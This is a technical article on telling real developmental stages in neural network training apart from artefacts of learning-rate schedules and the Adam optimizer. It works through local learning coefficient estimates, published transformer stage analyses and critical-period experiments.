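# Schedule controls for training stages: separating the optimizer's effects from changes in the network

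## Training stages, learning-rate schedules and the attribution problem

A schedule control is an experiment that repeats all or part of a neural network's training with a different learning rate or optimizer. It is used to find out whether an abrupt change during training occurred because the network learned something new or only because the training procedure's step size changed. Both can produce the same bend in a training curve, and the problem of deciding between them is called the attribution problem.

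Each training step computes the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts a batch of examples. The optimizer then moves the weights a short distance against the gradient of that loss. The learning rate controls the distance. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, the move is the learning rate times the gradient. Most runs vary the learning rate during training, following a schedule that the researcher fixes in advance.

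Loss usually falls unevenly over a training run, with flat stretches and sudden drops. Measurements of particular abilities, or of the geometry around the current weights, show similar abrupt changes. A training stage is a period that begins and ends with such a change. Researchers care about stages because some of them coincide with the formation of identifiable mechanisms in the network. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked a language model of about three million parameters. The model first predicted each token from the one before it, then learned common longer sequences, and later formed induction heads, which are attention heads that let a network complete a repeated sequence by copying what followed the first time. On this interpretation, a stage boundary is where the model moves from one solution to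 the prediction task to another.

### The local learning coefficient and the free energy formula

The mathematics behind that reading comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions, as they do in neural networks. The central quantity here is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how degenerate the loss is near a given parameter setting, meaning how much room there is to move the weights without increasing the loss.

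*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the LLC through volume. Near a local minimum w∗ of the loss L, V(ε) is the volume of weights whose loss exceeds L(w∗) by less than ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the LLC. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ = 1/4, so the low-loss volume is far larger when ε is small. Lower values mean more degeneracy. If the loss behaves like a sum of d squares, λ is d/2, half the number of directions that affect the loss. The LLC doesn't depend on the size of the curvature. The loss aw² has λ = 1/2 for any positive a, so a basin can become sharper or flatter while its LLC stays the same.

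The LLC matters for learning because of how a Bayesian posterior divides its probability among regions of parameter space. The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of the total weight that the prior and n data points together give to it, and the region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. To leading order,

F = nL + λ log n,

where L and λ are the loss and the LLC at the region's best point. With few data the second term counts for relatively more, and a degenerate region can win in spite of its higher loss. As n grows, nL outgrows λ log n and the advantage passes to regions that fit better, even if they are less degenerate. At some critical n the posterior moves from one to the other.

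### Transitions in sample size and in training time

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked this out for a network small enough to solve. The model compresses six input features into two dimensions and reconstructs them. Its weight vectors settle into regular polygons, among them a pentagon, which leaves one feature out, and a hexagon, which has a corner for each. The pentagon has loss 0.06874 and λ = 7; the hexagon has loss 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The extra 1.5 comes from three parameters that are free in the pentagon and fixed in the hexagon, at one half each. Chen and colleagues also kept a constant term, 2.75, for the prior's lower density at the hexagon. The two free energies are equal when

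−0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.75 = 0,

which gives n ≈ 601. (Without the constant the answer would be about 445, so the lower-order terms are not negligible at this scale.) When Chen and colleagues drew samples from the actual posterior, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 data points.

That is a Bayesian phase transition, which occurs as the sample size n changes, not over training time. Each n has its own posterior, and the posteriors on either side of the critical n concentrate in different regions of weight space. A dynamical transition occurs during training. The weights stay near one critical point of the loss, which produces a plateau, and then move to the neighborhood of another without passing near a third. SGD runs of the same toy model showed plateaus at the losses of the known critical points, and the estimated LLC rose as the loss dropped from one plateau to the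 next. The data set stayed at 1,000 points throughout, so a change in sample size could not have caused these transitions.

The resemblance led Chen and colleagues to their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that every dynamical transition in neural network training has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two phases. They added that neither kind of transition implies the other. In their own example, the posterior moves cleanly from the pentagon to the hexagon, but no SGD run did. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the paper, said on the podcast AXRP, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD training has no rigorous justification so far, and that it yields predictions that then have to be checked. Most of this checking has been retrospective. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers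 detect changes in the LLC after training and match them to known events, and nobody has yet predicted a transition before it occurred.

The free energy formula includes the sample size, the loss and the LLC, but not the learning rate, batch size or optimizer. Any of these last three could change the shape of a training curve without a corresponding change in the posterior. This concern is slight for the toy model, because Chen and colleagues report a single learning rate of 0.005 for their main runs and no schedule whose changes might explain the drops. It is greater for larger networks, which are usually trained with a learning-rate schedule.

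### Schedules, and what Adam adds

A schedule usually consists of a base learning rate and a shape that multiplies it. Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, write it as s(t) = α·φ(t/T), where α is the base rate, T is the planned number of steps and φ is a function between 0 and 1. The common shapes could affect a training curve at different points.

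| Schedule | Learning rate over the run | Where a bend could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup (an opening that most schedules share) | climbs from near zero to the peak, usually in a straight line | end of the climb |
| Constant | stays at the peak after any warmup | nowhere after warmup |
| Cosine | falls from the peak along half a cosine wave | no sharp point; steepest fall midway |
| One-cycle | one long climb to a high peak, then one long descent to well below the starting value | around the peak and late in the descent |
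| Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) | climbs, holds constant for most of the run, then falls quickly | start of the decay |

For the cosine shape, φ = (1 + cos πf)/2, where f is the fraction of the decay period that has passed. The rate is half its peak halfway through the decay and about 15 percent of its peak three quarters of the way through.

These schedule shapes are used because they improve training. In the searches that Naganuma and colleagues ran on linear regression, image classification and a small language model, the constant shape performed worst every time. They had deliberately chosen short runs on which constant rates do somewhat poorly, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about long runs, but its direction agrees with general practice. A decay phase helps by damping the noise that small batches put into the gradient. Warmup is usually justified by curvature. Alimisis, Islamov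 and Lucchi (2025) argue in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* that the loss surface is sharpest at the start and tolerates larger steps as the loss falls. A researcher who removes the schedule to study stages therefore also changes how well the network trains.

The learning rate is only part of the step size when the optimizer is Adam, the usual choice for language models. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

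mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

Both start at zero, so Adam corrects them upwards early in training, to m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The update is then

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + 10⁻⁸),

where ηₜ is the scheduled learning rate and the tiny constant prevents division by zero. With the standard settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the average of the gradient has a memory of about ten steps and the average of its square a memory of about a thousand.

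That mismatch alone can cause a burst of large updates. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, so that each update equals the learning rate, and the gradient then jumps to 10 and stays there. Ten steps later, m has risen to 6.9 but v has only reached 2.0, so the update is 6.9/√2.0, or nearly five times the learning rate. Over the next few thousand steps, v catches up and the update returns to its old size. The schedule hasn't changed, but someone who saw only the weights would find the burst of fast movement they would expect at a stage boundary.

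### A drop in loss with nothing learned

The simplest schedule-made change needs one weight and no Adam. Let the loss be L(w) = hw²/2, with curvature h and its minimum at zero, and let SGD receive the true gradient hw plus independent noise ξ of mean zero and variance σ². Each step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η(hwₜ + ξₜ) = (1 − ηh)wₜ − ηξₜ.

The first term pulls the weight towards the minimum and the second knocks it away again. Provided ηh lies between 0 and 2, the two come into balance, and the weight ends up jittering around zero with a steady variance V. Since the noise is independent of the current position, V must satisfy

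V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ².

Solving for V gives ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)). The average loss above the minimum is hV/2, or

excess loss = ησ²/(2(2 − ηh)),

and when ηh is small this is close to ησ²/4. The curvature has dropped out; what remains is the learning rate times the noise.

With h = 1 and σ² = 1, the excess loss at η = 0.1 is 0.1/3.8 = 0.0263. Cutting the rate to 0.01 reduces it to 0.01/3.98 = 0.0025, about a tenth of what it was. The recorded loss falls by 0.024, even though neither the minimum nor anything the model could be said to know has changed. After the cut, the gap to the new level is multiplied by 0.99² at each step, so 99 percent of it is gone within about 230 steps, which looks like a nearly vertical drop on a plot of a 100,000-step run.

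Real networks have many directions of very different curvature. In a direction a thousand times flatter, the same settling would take some 230,000 steps, so a cut in the learning rate tends to give a quick drop in loss followed by a long, slow decline. Gradient noise also shrinks as a network comes to fit its training data. With Adam, the formula changes but the excess is still proportional to η. Near a minimum, where noise dominates the gradient, √v̂ is roughly σ, so Adam behaves like SGD with learning rate η/σ and the excess is roughly ησ/4.

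### How the same cut can move an LLC estimate

The cut doesn't change the true LLC, which is defined by the shape of the loss around a minimum, because it leaves that shape alone. In the one-weight example, the true LLC is 1/2 before and after the cut. But researchers can't measure the volume V(ε) directly in a large network, so they use an estimate that depends on where the weights are.

Lau and colleagues obtain it by sampling. Starting from a saved checkpoint w∗, a noisy random walk explores nearby weights, with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w∗‖²). The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the loss confines the walk, and the localization strength γ acts as a spring that ties it to the checkpoint. The estimate compares the average loss along the walk with the loss at the checkpoint:

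λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w∗)).

If the loss rises little as the sampler moves away from its starting point, the surrounding region is degenerate and λ̂ is small. The default is β = 1/log n. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) still uses this formula for λ̂, applying it to transformers with a sampler that adapts its step sizes. Hoogland and colleagues replaced the factor nβ with m/log m, where m is the sampler's batch size. For their language models m was 100, which makes the factor about 21.7.

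Lowering the learning rate reduces the checkpoint's loss L(w∗) by some amount δ. If the sampled average E[L(w)] does not change, the LLC estimate rises by nβδ. In the one-weight example, δ is 0.0238 and nβ is 21.7, so the rise is 0.52, slightly more than the true LLC.

The conclusion depends on that condition, which holds exactly in the example when γ = 0 and the walk is long enough, because the average loss then depends only on the basin and not on where the walk started. With a spring, the walk stays near the checkpoint, so when the checkpoint moves to lower loss, the sampled average falls too. Both cases can be computed for the quadratic, averaging over checkpoints from the steady state. The case with a spring uses γ = 100, the value that Hoogland and colleagues state for their two-layer language model.

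| Learning rate | Excess loss | Average λ̂, γ = 0 | Average λ̂, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0263 | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Rise after the cut | | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The spring removes about two thirds of the artefact here, but it also pulls the estimate far below the true value of 1/2. In a real network, the lower rate may also let the weights settle in a region whose degeneracy really is different. Then E[L(w)] changes for a reason unrelated to noise, and the formula alone doesn't show how much of the rise is due to each cause.

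The underlying difficulty is that the theory defines the LLC at local minima, and a checkpoint in the middle of training is usually not one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this and report that strong localization nevertheless gave them stable estimates throughout training, but they leave the explanation open. In *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Barajas-Solano (2026) trained a small network to solve a heat equation. He warns that early in training the sampler reaches weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, which makes the estimates small and possibly negative. By the end of training, the estimates were about 9.5 at both of the Adam learning rates he tried, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. That agreement is reassuring about the solution but is a weak test of the artefact, because the one final loss he reports is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and in that run even a sampler that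 reached zero loss would shift the estimate by less than 0.001.

Lau and colleagues' results on image classifiers are harder to interpret. They trained ResNet18 at several SGD learning rates and found that higher rates went with lower LLC estimates, which they took as a sign that large steps favor simpler solutions. Jitter above the minimum would produce the same ordering, because excess loss lowers the estimate. But the training loss reached zero in most runs, leaving hardly any excess to lower the estimate there. Their interpretation is therefore better supported at the end of training than in the middle, where stage boundaries lie.

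### Three verdicts and four properties

A marked change in a run can be one of three kinds. It is schedule-made if the learning rate or the optimizer's state caused the change in loss or geometry and no new structure formed in the network, as with the one-weight model. It is schedule-triggered if the structural change is real but whether or when it happens depends on the schedule. An example would be an induction head that formed during the final decay and would not have formed at the peak learning rate. It is schedule-independent if the same structural change recurs under different schedules, in the same order and at about the same point.

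Loss curves cannot show whether a schedule change lowered the loss directly or triggered a change in the network, because the loss drops in both cases. Telling them apart requires a structural marker, which is a measurement of one specific mechanism or behavior. For induction heads, the usual marker is the prefix-matching score, which measures how strongly an attention head attends to a token's earlier occurrence when that token repeats. If the loss drops when the learning rate falls but the score does not change, the drop gives no evidence of a new induction head, though another, unmeasured mechanism may have changed.

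A control seldom settles a stage as a whole. It tests particular properties of it, and these can come apart.

The most basic property is presence, which is whether the change happens at all under another schedule. Order is whether it keeps its place among the other changes. Timing is whether it comes at the same point, measured either in steps or in accumulated learning rate, the sum of the rates over all steps. A thousand steps at a rate of 0.01 and ten thousand steps at 0.001 both have an accumulated learning rate of 10. For small steps and little noise, they carry the weights about equally far along the same path. A stage that arrives ten times later in steps may therefore arrive at exactly the same accumulated learning rate, so a report that a stage "moved" means little unless the measure is stated. The last property, abruptness, is the easiest to mistake for a fact about the network.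 In the one-weight example, a sudden cut in the learning rate produces a sharp drop, while a linear decay over 10,000 steps would produce a gradual decline to the same level.

Curvature during training shows both a pattern that persists across learning rates and a level that the learning rate sets. Alimisis and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter language model at several constant learning rates and with two kinds of initialization. Each time, the curvature first fell and then rose, and the turn came at the same loss. The runs did not compare different schedule shapes. Later in training, curvature stops rising and fluctuates around a ceiling set by the learning rate. A schedule that lowered the rate at that point would raise the ceiling, so the curvature could start to climb again.

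The properties also differ in what they mean for singular learning theory. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis concerns presence. It holds that where training passes from one phase to another, a posterior transition between the same phases should exist. When Chen and colleagues compare the two sequences, they also assume that the transitions come in the same order in training time as in sample size. Neither claim predicts the step at which a transition occurs or how steep it is, so a control can shift a stage by thousands of steps, or smooth it out, without contradicting the hypothesis. But if a control removes the loss drop and leaves every structural marker unchanged, there is no longer a reason to look for a Bayesian counterpart to that drop.

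## Stages in two small transformers trained under different schedules

Hoogland and colleagues trained two small transformers and divided both runs into stages by the same rule. One was a language model trained at a constant learning rate, and the other was a regression model trained on a synthetic task under a one-cycle schedule, which changed the learning rate at every step. They did not design this as a schedule control, and the models differ in so many other ways that comparing them directly would show little about the schedule's effect. However, the published settings are enough to calculate the learning rate at each stage boundary and examine whether the schedule could have caused that boundary.

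### How LLC plateaus set the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries from the LLC curve alone. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, fitted a smooth curve through the estimates, and placed a boundary at each plateau, where the curve's slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step is zero. This follows the free energy picture, in which the posterior stays in one region until another has lower free energy, so a plateau in the LLC should separate one change in the model from the next.

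A boundary is easy to place where the LLC turns from rising to falling, because the slope crosses zero. If the LLC rises, pauses and rises again, the slope may never reach zero. In that case, the boundary goes where the slope is flattest, provided the slope is also below a chosen tolerance.

The logarithm matters for these pauses. By the chain rule,

dλ/d(log t) = t · dλ/dt,

so a drift of 0.001 per step counts as a slope of 1 at step 1,000 and as a slope of 320 at step 320,000. They chose log time because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. A true turning point stays where it is on either axis, since zero times t is still zero, but a pause can pass the tolerance on one axis and fail it on the other. They list this choice among four to which the boundaries are sensitive; the others are the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance. With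 those fixed, the procedure runs without human judgment.

The same reasoning applies to accumulated learning rate. When the learning rate is constant, the accumulated rate is a fixed multiple of the step count t, so its logarithm differs from log t only by a constant and both measures give the same stage boundaries. When the learning rate varies, only the turning points are certain to fall at the same steps under both measures.

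### The language model: a constant rate

The language model has two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward layers, which transformers usually have. It trained for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens, using AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The learning rate was 0.001 throughout, with no scheduler and therefore no warmup.

After finding the plateaus, Hoogland and colleagues looked for structural and behavioral changes that coincided with the stages between them.

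| Language stage | Steps | Matched changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | predictions approach the frequencies of token pairs |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | token positions start to matter; common three- and four-token sequences improve |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads develop; the LLC falls |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form; later tokens in a text become easier to predict |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | none found |

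The marker for language stage 1 is the bigram score, the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the actual frequencies with which one token follows another. It reached its minimum near step 900, only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. Setting the positional embedding, the weights that encode where a token stands in the text, to zero tests whether the model uses word order. This made almost no difference to the loss before step 900 but clearly raised it afterwards.

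Induction needs two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head in the first layer attends to the token before the current one, and an induction head in the second layer uses that information to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The trained model had two of each. Hoogland and colleagues measured the prefix-matching score on 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens, each with one token deliberately repeated. The score rose for both induction heads during language stage 4. Over the same steps, the loss at the 500th token fell relative to the loss at the 50th, as expected if the model was learning to use earlier tokens.

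The stages match the markers only loosely in places. Previous-token scores rose through stages 3 and 4, not just stage 3. The heads that later formed the induction circuit had already begun to read from one another's outputs in stage 2, before any change in attention patterns or predictions.

The learning rate was constant, so changes in it cannot have directly caused any of the four boundaries. That includes the fall in the LLC between steps 6,500 and 8,500, which a rising rate might have caused. But a single constant-rate run doesn't show that the stages are independent of the schedule. Induction heads, for instance, might form later or not at all at a tenth of this rate, and finding out would require runs under other schedules.

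A one-layer model trained in the same way also reached its bigram minimum, began to use its positional embedding and started to improve on common sequences at step 900. Since depth made no difference to the timing, something that both runs shared probably sets it. The data is the obvious candidate, but Adam could also be responsible, because it averages squared gradients over about a thousand steps in both models. A constant learning rate does not remove this confound.

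### The regression model: a one-cycle rate

The regression model has 51,717 parameters and learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. Each input sequence has a hidden vector **t** of four numbers. The model receives up to eight pairs (x, y), where y is **t**·x plus noise of variance 0.125, and predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs. Each of the 500,000 training steps uses 256 new sequences.

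In regression stage 1 (steps 0 to 1,000), the model learns to predict zero whatever the context, which is the best prediction it can make without using the examples. In regression stage 2 (steps 1,000 to 40,000), it learns to infer the hidden vector from the examples. The LLC rises in both stages.

The LLC then falls through regression stages 3 (steps 40,000 to 126,000) and 4 (steps 126,000 to 320,000). The model continues to improve on typical sequences but gets worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Meanwhile, many weights in its final layer normalization shrink to zero. Layer normalization rescales the network's internal activations, with one learned weight for each dimension, so a zero weight blocks the signal from that dimension. In stage 4, weights in earlier normalization layers also shrink to zero. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in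 the LLC, since later weights that depended on those dimensions can now vary without affecting the output. They found no significant change in regression stage 5.

### The schedule laid over the regression stages

The learning rate rises in a straight line for the first 250,000 steps, peaks at 0.003, and falls in a straight line for the rest. What follows is an analysis of these published settings, not a finding of Hoogland and colleagues, who do not compare the schedule with the boundaries. It needs one assumption, because they do not state the starting rate. Their scheduler, OneCycleLR, shares its name with one in the PyTorch software library, which by default starts at one twenty-fifth of the peak, or 0.00012 here. The rate at step t of the climb is then

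η(t) = 0.00012 + 0.00288 · t/250,000,

and summing it gives the accumulated learning rate. The last column of the table converts each accumulated rate into steps of a hypothetical run at a constant 0.00153, the average over the whole cycle.

| Point in the run | Step | Learning rate | Accumulated learning rate | Equivalent step at a constant 0.00153 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of regression stage 1 | 1,000 | 0.00013 | 0.13 | 80 |
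| End of regression stage 2 | 40,000 | 0.00058 | 14 | 9,000 |
| End of regression stage 3 | 126,000 | 0.0016 | 107 | 70,000 |
| Peak of the schedule | 250,000 | 0.0030 | 390 | 255,000 |
| End of regression stage 4 | 320,000 | 0.0022 | 571 | 373,000 |

If the learning rate started at zero instead, it would be only 0.000012 at the first boundary, but the later values would hardly change (0.00048, 0.0015 and 0.0022).

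The boundary nearest the schedule's peak comes 70,000 steps after it. Under the simplest schedule explanation, there would be a boundary at the peak itself, the only point where the schedule changes direction. Checkpoints in that part of the run are at most 5,000 steps apart, so poor resolution can't account for the gap. The model's behavior on extreme inputs also changes direction at around 4,000, 23,000, 80,000 and 130,000 steps, none of which is near the peak.

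The schedule is harder to rule out as a cause of regression stage 3. The whole stage occurs while the learning rate is climbing, and the rate grows by a factor of 2.7 as the LLC falls. A higher rate makes the weights jitter more, which raises the checkpoint's loss and lowers the LLC estimate, so the schedule pushes the estimate in the direction it moved.

Jitter alone is still a poor explanation. The LLC rose during regression stage 2 while the learning rate more than quadrupled, and it was still falling between steps 250,000 and 320,000, when the rate had begun to drop. Repeated LLC estimates in this setting have a standard deviation of about 4.2, and the estimator's multiplier nβ is either 67 or 148, depending on which of two formulas in the appendix is used. To move the estimate by 4.2, jitter would therefore have to add roughly 0.03 to 0.06 to the checkpoint's loss, and more once the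 sampler's pull toward the checkpoint is included. That increase would be easy to see, because noise in the data sets the minimum loss at only 0.125, yet performance on typical sequences was improving at the time. The improvement could have masked some jitter, but probably not enough to produce a large fall in the LLC.

The stages could also begin when the learning rate crosses a threshold. For example, the normalization weights might begin to collapse once the rate rises past about 0.0006, and some other change might begin at 0.0016. If these effects were reversible, they should undo themselves when the rate falls back past 0.0016 at around 369,000 steps and 0.0006 at around 452,000. Regression stage 5 covers both points and has no boundary. But weights that have reached zero may stay there, and an irreversible threshold would produce exactly the published pattern.

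The collapse is a change inside the network, so if regression stage 3 were purely an effect of the schedule, the collapse would have to be a coincidence. It remains open whether the schedule triggered the collapse or whether it happened independently of the schedule. Hoogland and colleagues note that the weights collapsed without weight decay or dropout, the usual techniques for keeping a network simple, and suggest that the optimizer or the model has a built-in bias towards simpler solutions. The learning rate is part of the optimizer, so this suggestion doesn't rule out the schedule as the trigger.

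The curvature of the loss, measured by the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), rose at first, began to fall at about step 20,000, and rose again from about step 120,000. The fall fits the learning-rate ceiling on curvature described in the previous section, because a rising learning rate lowers the ceiling. The later rise does not fit, since the learning rate kept rising until step 250,000. The comparison is only approximate because Adam scales each weight's update separately.

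Rerunning the regression model at a constant learning rate would distinguish between these interpretations, and the table lists the predicted results. If the stages follow accumulated learning rate, the collapse should begin at about 9,000 steps. If they follow the number of examples seen, it should begin at about 40,000. If the collapse requires a rising rate, it should not occur. Hoogland and colleagues report no such run. Their closest experiment used regression models with a peak rate of 0.01, trained on limited sets of hidden vectors. These models also went through a period of predicting without the context, so the behavior of regression stage 1 still occurs after a threefold change in peak rate. However, the models also lacked one of the usual attention matrices by mistake, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of peak rate, and it does not cover the later stages.

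### What five seeds can rule out

Each model was one of five trained with different random seeds. The first four stages appeared in all five language runs, but stage 5 split into further stages in three of them. All five stages appeared in every regression run, with what Hoogland and colleagues call remarkably little variance.

This makes it unlikely that the language model's stages result from a particular order of training data or set of initial weights. The evidence is slightly weaker for the regression model, because the appendix is inconsistent about whether its seeds differed in initial weights.

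Comparing seeds cannot isolate the schedule's effect, because every regression run had the same learning rate at each step. A boundary created by the schedule would therefore replicate perfectly across seeds. Close agreement between seeds could mean that the data fix the order and timing of learning, or that the shared schedule does. The language runs don't have this problem, but they all used the same constant learning rate and Adam settings, so they cannot show how changing either would affect the stages.

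### Transient ridge solutions and a third schedule

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a similar regression task under another schedule. The learning rate climbed linearly from 0 to 0.003 over the first 50,000 steps and stayed there until training ended at step 150,000. They also changed the data by drawing each sequence's hidden vector from a fixed list of M vectors, called tasks, instead of generating a new one for every sequence. They trained a separate model for each of many values of M.

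Two solutions compete in this setting. Ridge regression treats the hidden vector as a fresh draw from a Gaussian distribution and estimates it as

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X and Y hold the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. It works equally well on tasks that the model has never seen. The specialized solution has memorized the M tasks. It predicts with their weighted average, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. It has the lower loss on the training tasks, but fails on new ones.

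With very few tasks, the models went straight to the specialized solution. With 362 or more, they approached ridge and stayed there. With 16 to 128, they approached ridge and then left it to specialize, which Carroll and colleagues call transient ridge. They date the departure to the step where the loss on new tasks is lowest.

They explain this by the trade-off in the free energy formula. For these values of M, they expect ridge to have the higher loss and the lower LLC, so a posterior would favor ridge at first and move to the specialized solution as data accumulate. More tasks narrow the loss gap and make memorization more complex, so the switch should come later. To check this, they estimated the LLC of the finished models. For models that had specialized, it rose with M and passed the value for ridge at about the number of tasks where transience began. Above M = 32 it unexpectedly leveled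 off, which they think may mean that these models' memorization is incomplete.

Every model in this experiment had the same initial weights and the same schedule, so the schedule can't explain why a model trained on 64 tasks makes the detour and a model trained on two does not. This is strong evidence that the schedule did not produce transient ridge.

The timing of the departures is less certain. Comparing the published dates with the schedule shows that every departure happens while the learning rate is still climbing linearly from zero (again an analysis of the settings, which Carroll and colleagues do not make). The departure comes at 2,570 steps for M = 16 and at 14,700 for M = 128, a factor of 5.7. During this climb, accumulated learning rate grows with the square of the step count, so the factor is about 33 when measured that way. The departures come in the same order by either measure,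 but a claim about how steeply the delay grows with M would need a run at a constant learning rate or a stated measure of time.

Carroll and colleagues report that the LLC generally falls in these models too, for all values of M, and they suspect the same collapse of internal weights. The fall overlaps very roughly with the lowest loss on new tasks in models near the threshold where transience stops. That minimum comes at about 15,000 to 30,000 steps, so the fall seems to begin while the learning rate is rising here too. They describe it as a feature of late training, so some of it probably happened after step 50,000, when the rate was constant. A rising rate can't have caused that part.

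Comparing the two regression experiments doesn't show whether the number of training sequences or the accumulated learning rate is the right measure of when the decline begins. The decline began after about 10 million sequences and an accumulated rate of 14 in one experiment, and after very roughly 15 to 30 million sequences and an accumulated rate of 6 to 27 in the other. Both measures are compatible with a common trigger, and the models also differ in size, batch size and task.

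Carroll and colleagues suggest that the collapse may make a network less able to change. That would explain why models trained on many tasks never leave ridge, although the Bayesian account says that these models eventually should. If this is right and the schedule triggers the collapse, then the threshold of around 200 to 300 tasks would depend partly on the schedule.

### Attention heads that share one learning rate

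Comparing parts of a single network avoids some of these difficulties. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) returned to the two-layer language transformers in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They describe these as the same models, which implies the constant learning rate of 0.001. Their weight-refined LLC measures one component at a time, such as a single attention head, by letting the sampler move only that component's weights. A data-refined LLC uses the same model but computes the loss on different data, such as computer code.

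The curves for the individual heads start out alike and then separate. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape with a standard clustering algorithm, and the groups matched the head functions they had identified independently. The two induction heads had nearly the same weight-refined LLC at the end of training, but one scored much higher on code. When the researchers disabled each head in turn, the higher-scoring one mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters. The two heads also formed several thousand steps apart.

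All heads in a network have the same scheduled learning rate at every step, so a difference in timing between two heads can't come from the schedule alone, even under a one-cycle schedule. Comparing heads within one run is therefore a partial control that doesn't need a second training run. It is only partial because Adam scales each weight's updates by that weight's own gradient history, and a change in the shared learning rate could affect heads differently if they are at different points in their development.

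### Criticism of the LLC as a tracker of circuits

All of this assumes that changes in the LLC reflect changes in circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation. The published evidence for that is correlational, and Hoogland and colleagues say that they have not established a causal link. They also expect only large changes to produce a plateau of their own. Some changes in the LLC have no known circuit explanation. In their one-layer language model, for example, the estimate dropped between steps 400 and 900, and they did not closely investigate why.

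Nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, so Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the values. The sampler settings can also move a stage's boundaries. With slightly different settings, the stage in which the language model's LLC falls ran from 5,500 to 8,000 steps on some datasets, instead of 6,500 to 8,500. Wang and colleagues thought the settings were a more likely cause than the data. A shift of that size doesn't cast doubt on whether the stage exists, but it would hide a small effect of the schedule on its timing.

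In 2026, a critic raised a sharper objection by retraining the toy model of superposition, the small compressing network from the previous section. The event to detect was a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, from about 1.8 to 2. Only about a quarter of 20 seeds with identical settings showed a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points. But the critic also varied the data's sparsity, or how often the input features are absent. At a sparsity of 0.3, where the network keeps just two features and no jump occurs, the LLC drifted about three times as much over training as at 0.7, where the jump can happen. The LLC also responded only to the later change in rank, not to the first appearance of the features at around step 700.

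These are informal results on a tiny network, and they count against some uses of the LLC more than others. Hoogland and colleagues do not use total drift to draw boundaries, and a plateau rule might have ignored much of it. The results do undermine any inference that a circuit formed because the LLC changed. Regression stage 3 might have invited that inference if the normalization weights had not collapsed at the same time. The critic's reported comparisons varied the seed and the sparsity but not the learning rate, so they do not show how much of the drift comes from the optimizer.

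## Constant learning rates: critical periods and induction heads

The simplest schedule control is to train the same network again at a constant learning rate. If a stage still appears, no change in the learning rate can have caused it. If the stage disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because a constant rate also affects how fast and how stably the network learns. Critical periods in image classifiers still appeared at a constant rate, but induction heads in a small language model did not form in the training time allowed.

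### A temporary blur and a falling learning rate

In animals, a critical period is a window early in life when a temporary sensory deficit does permanent damage. Kittens with one eye covered during this window permanently lose vision in that eye. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in a convolutional network trained to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. For the first t₀ epochs (passes through the training set), they shrank each 32 × 32 image to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again to blur out fine detail. They then trained for 160 more epochs on sharp images, so every network saw the same number of sharp images regardless of t₀.

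If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. Achille and colleagues also applied the blur for a fixed 40 epochs at different points in training. It did the most damage around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or none later. Temporarily turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels did no lasting harm.

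The learning rate offers another explanation for the damage. It started at 0.05 and fell by 3 percent every epoch. If the schedule ran on when the blur ended, the accumulated learning rate over the 160 sharp epochs (counted per epoch, not per step) was

0.05 × 0.97^t₀ × (1 − 0.97¹⁶⁰)/0.03 ≈ 1.65 × 0.97^t₀.

The accumulated learning rate on sharp images is 1.65 for a network that never saw blurred images and 0.27 for one that saw them for 60 epochs. The second network sees just as many sharp images but has only a sixth of the accumulated rate, so it might fail to recover simply because its steps have become too small.

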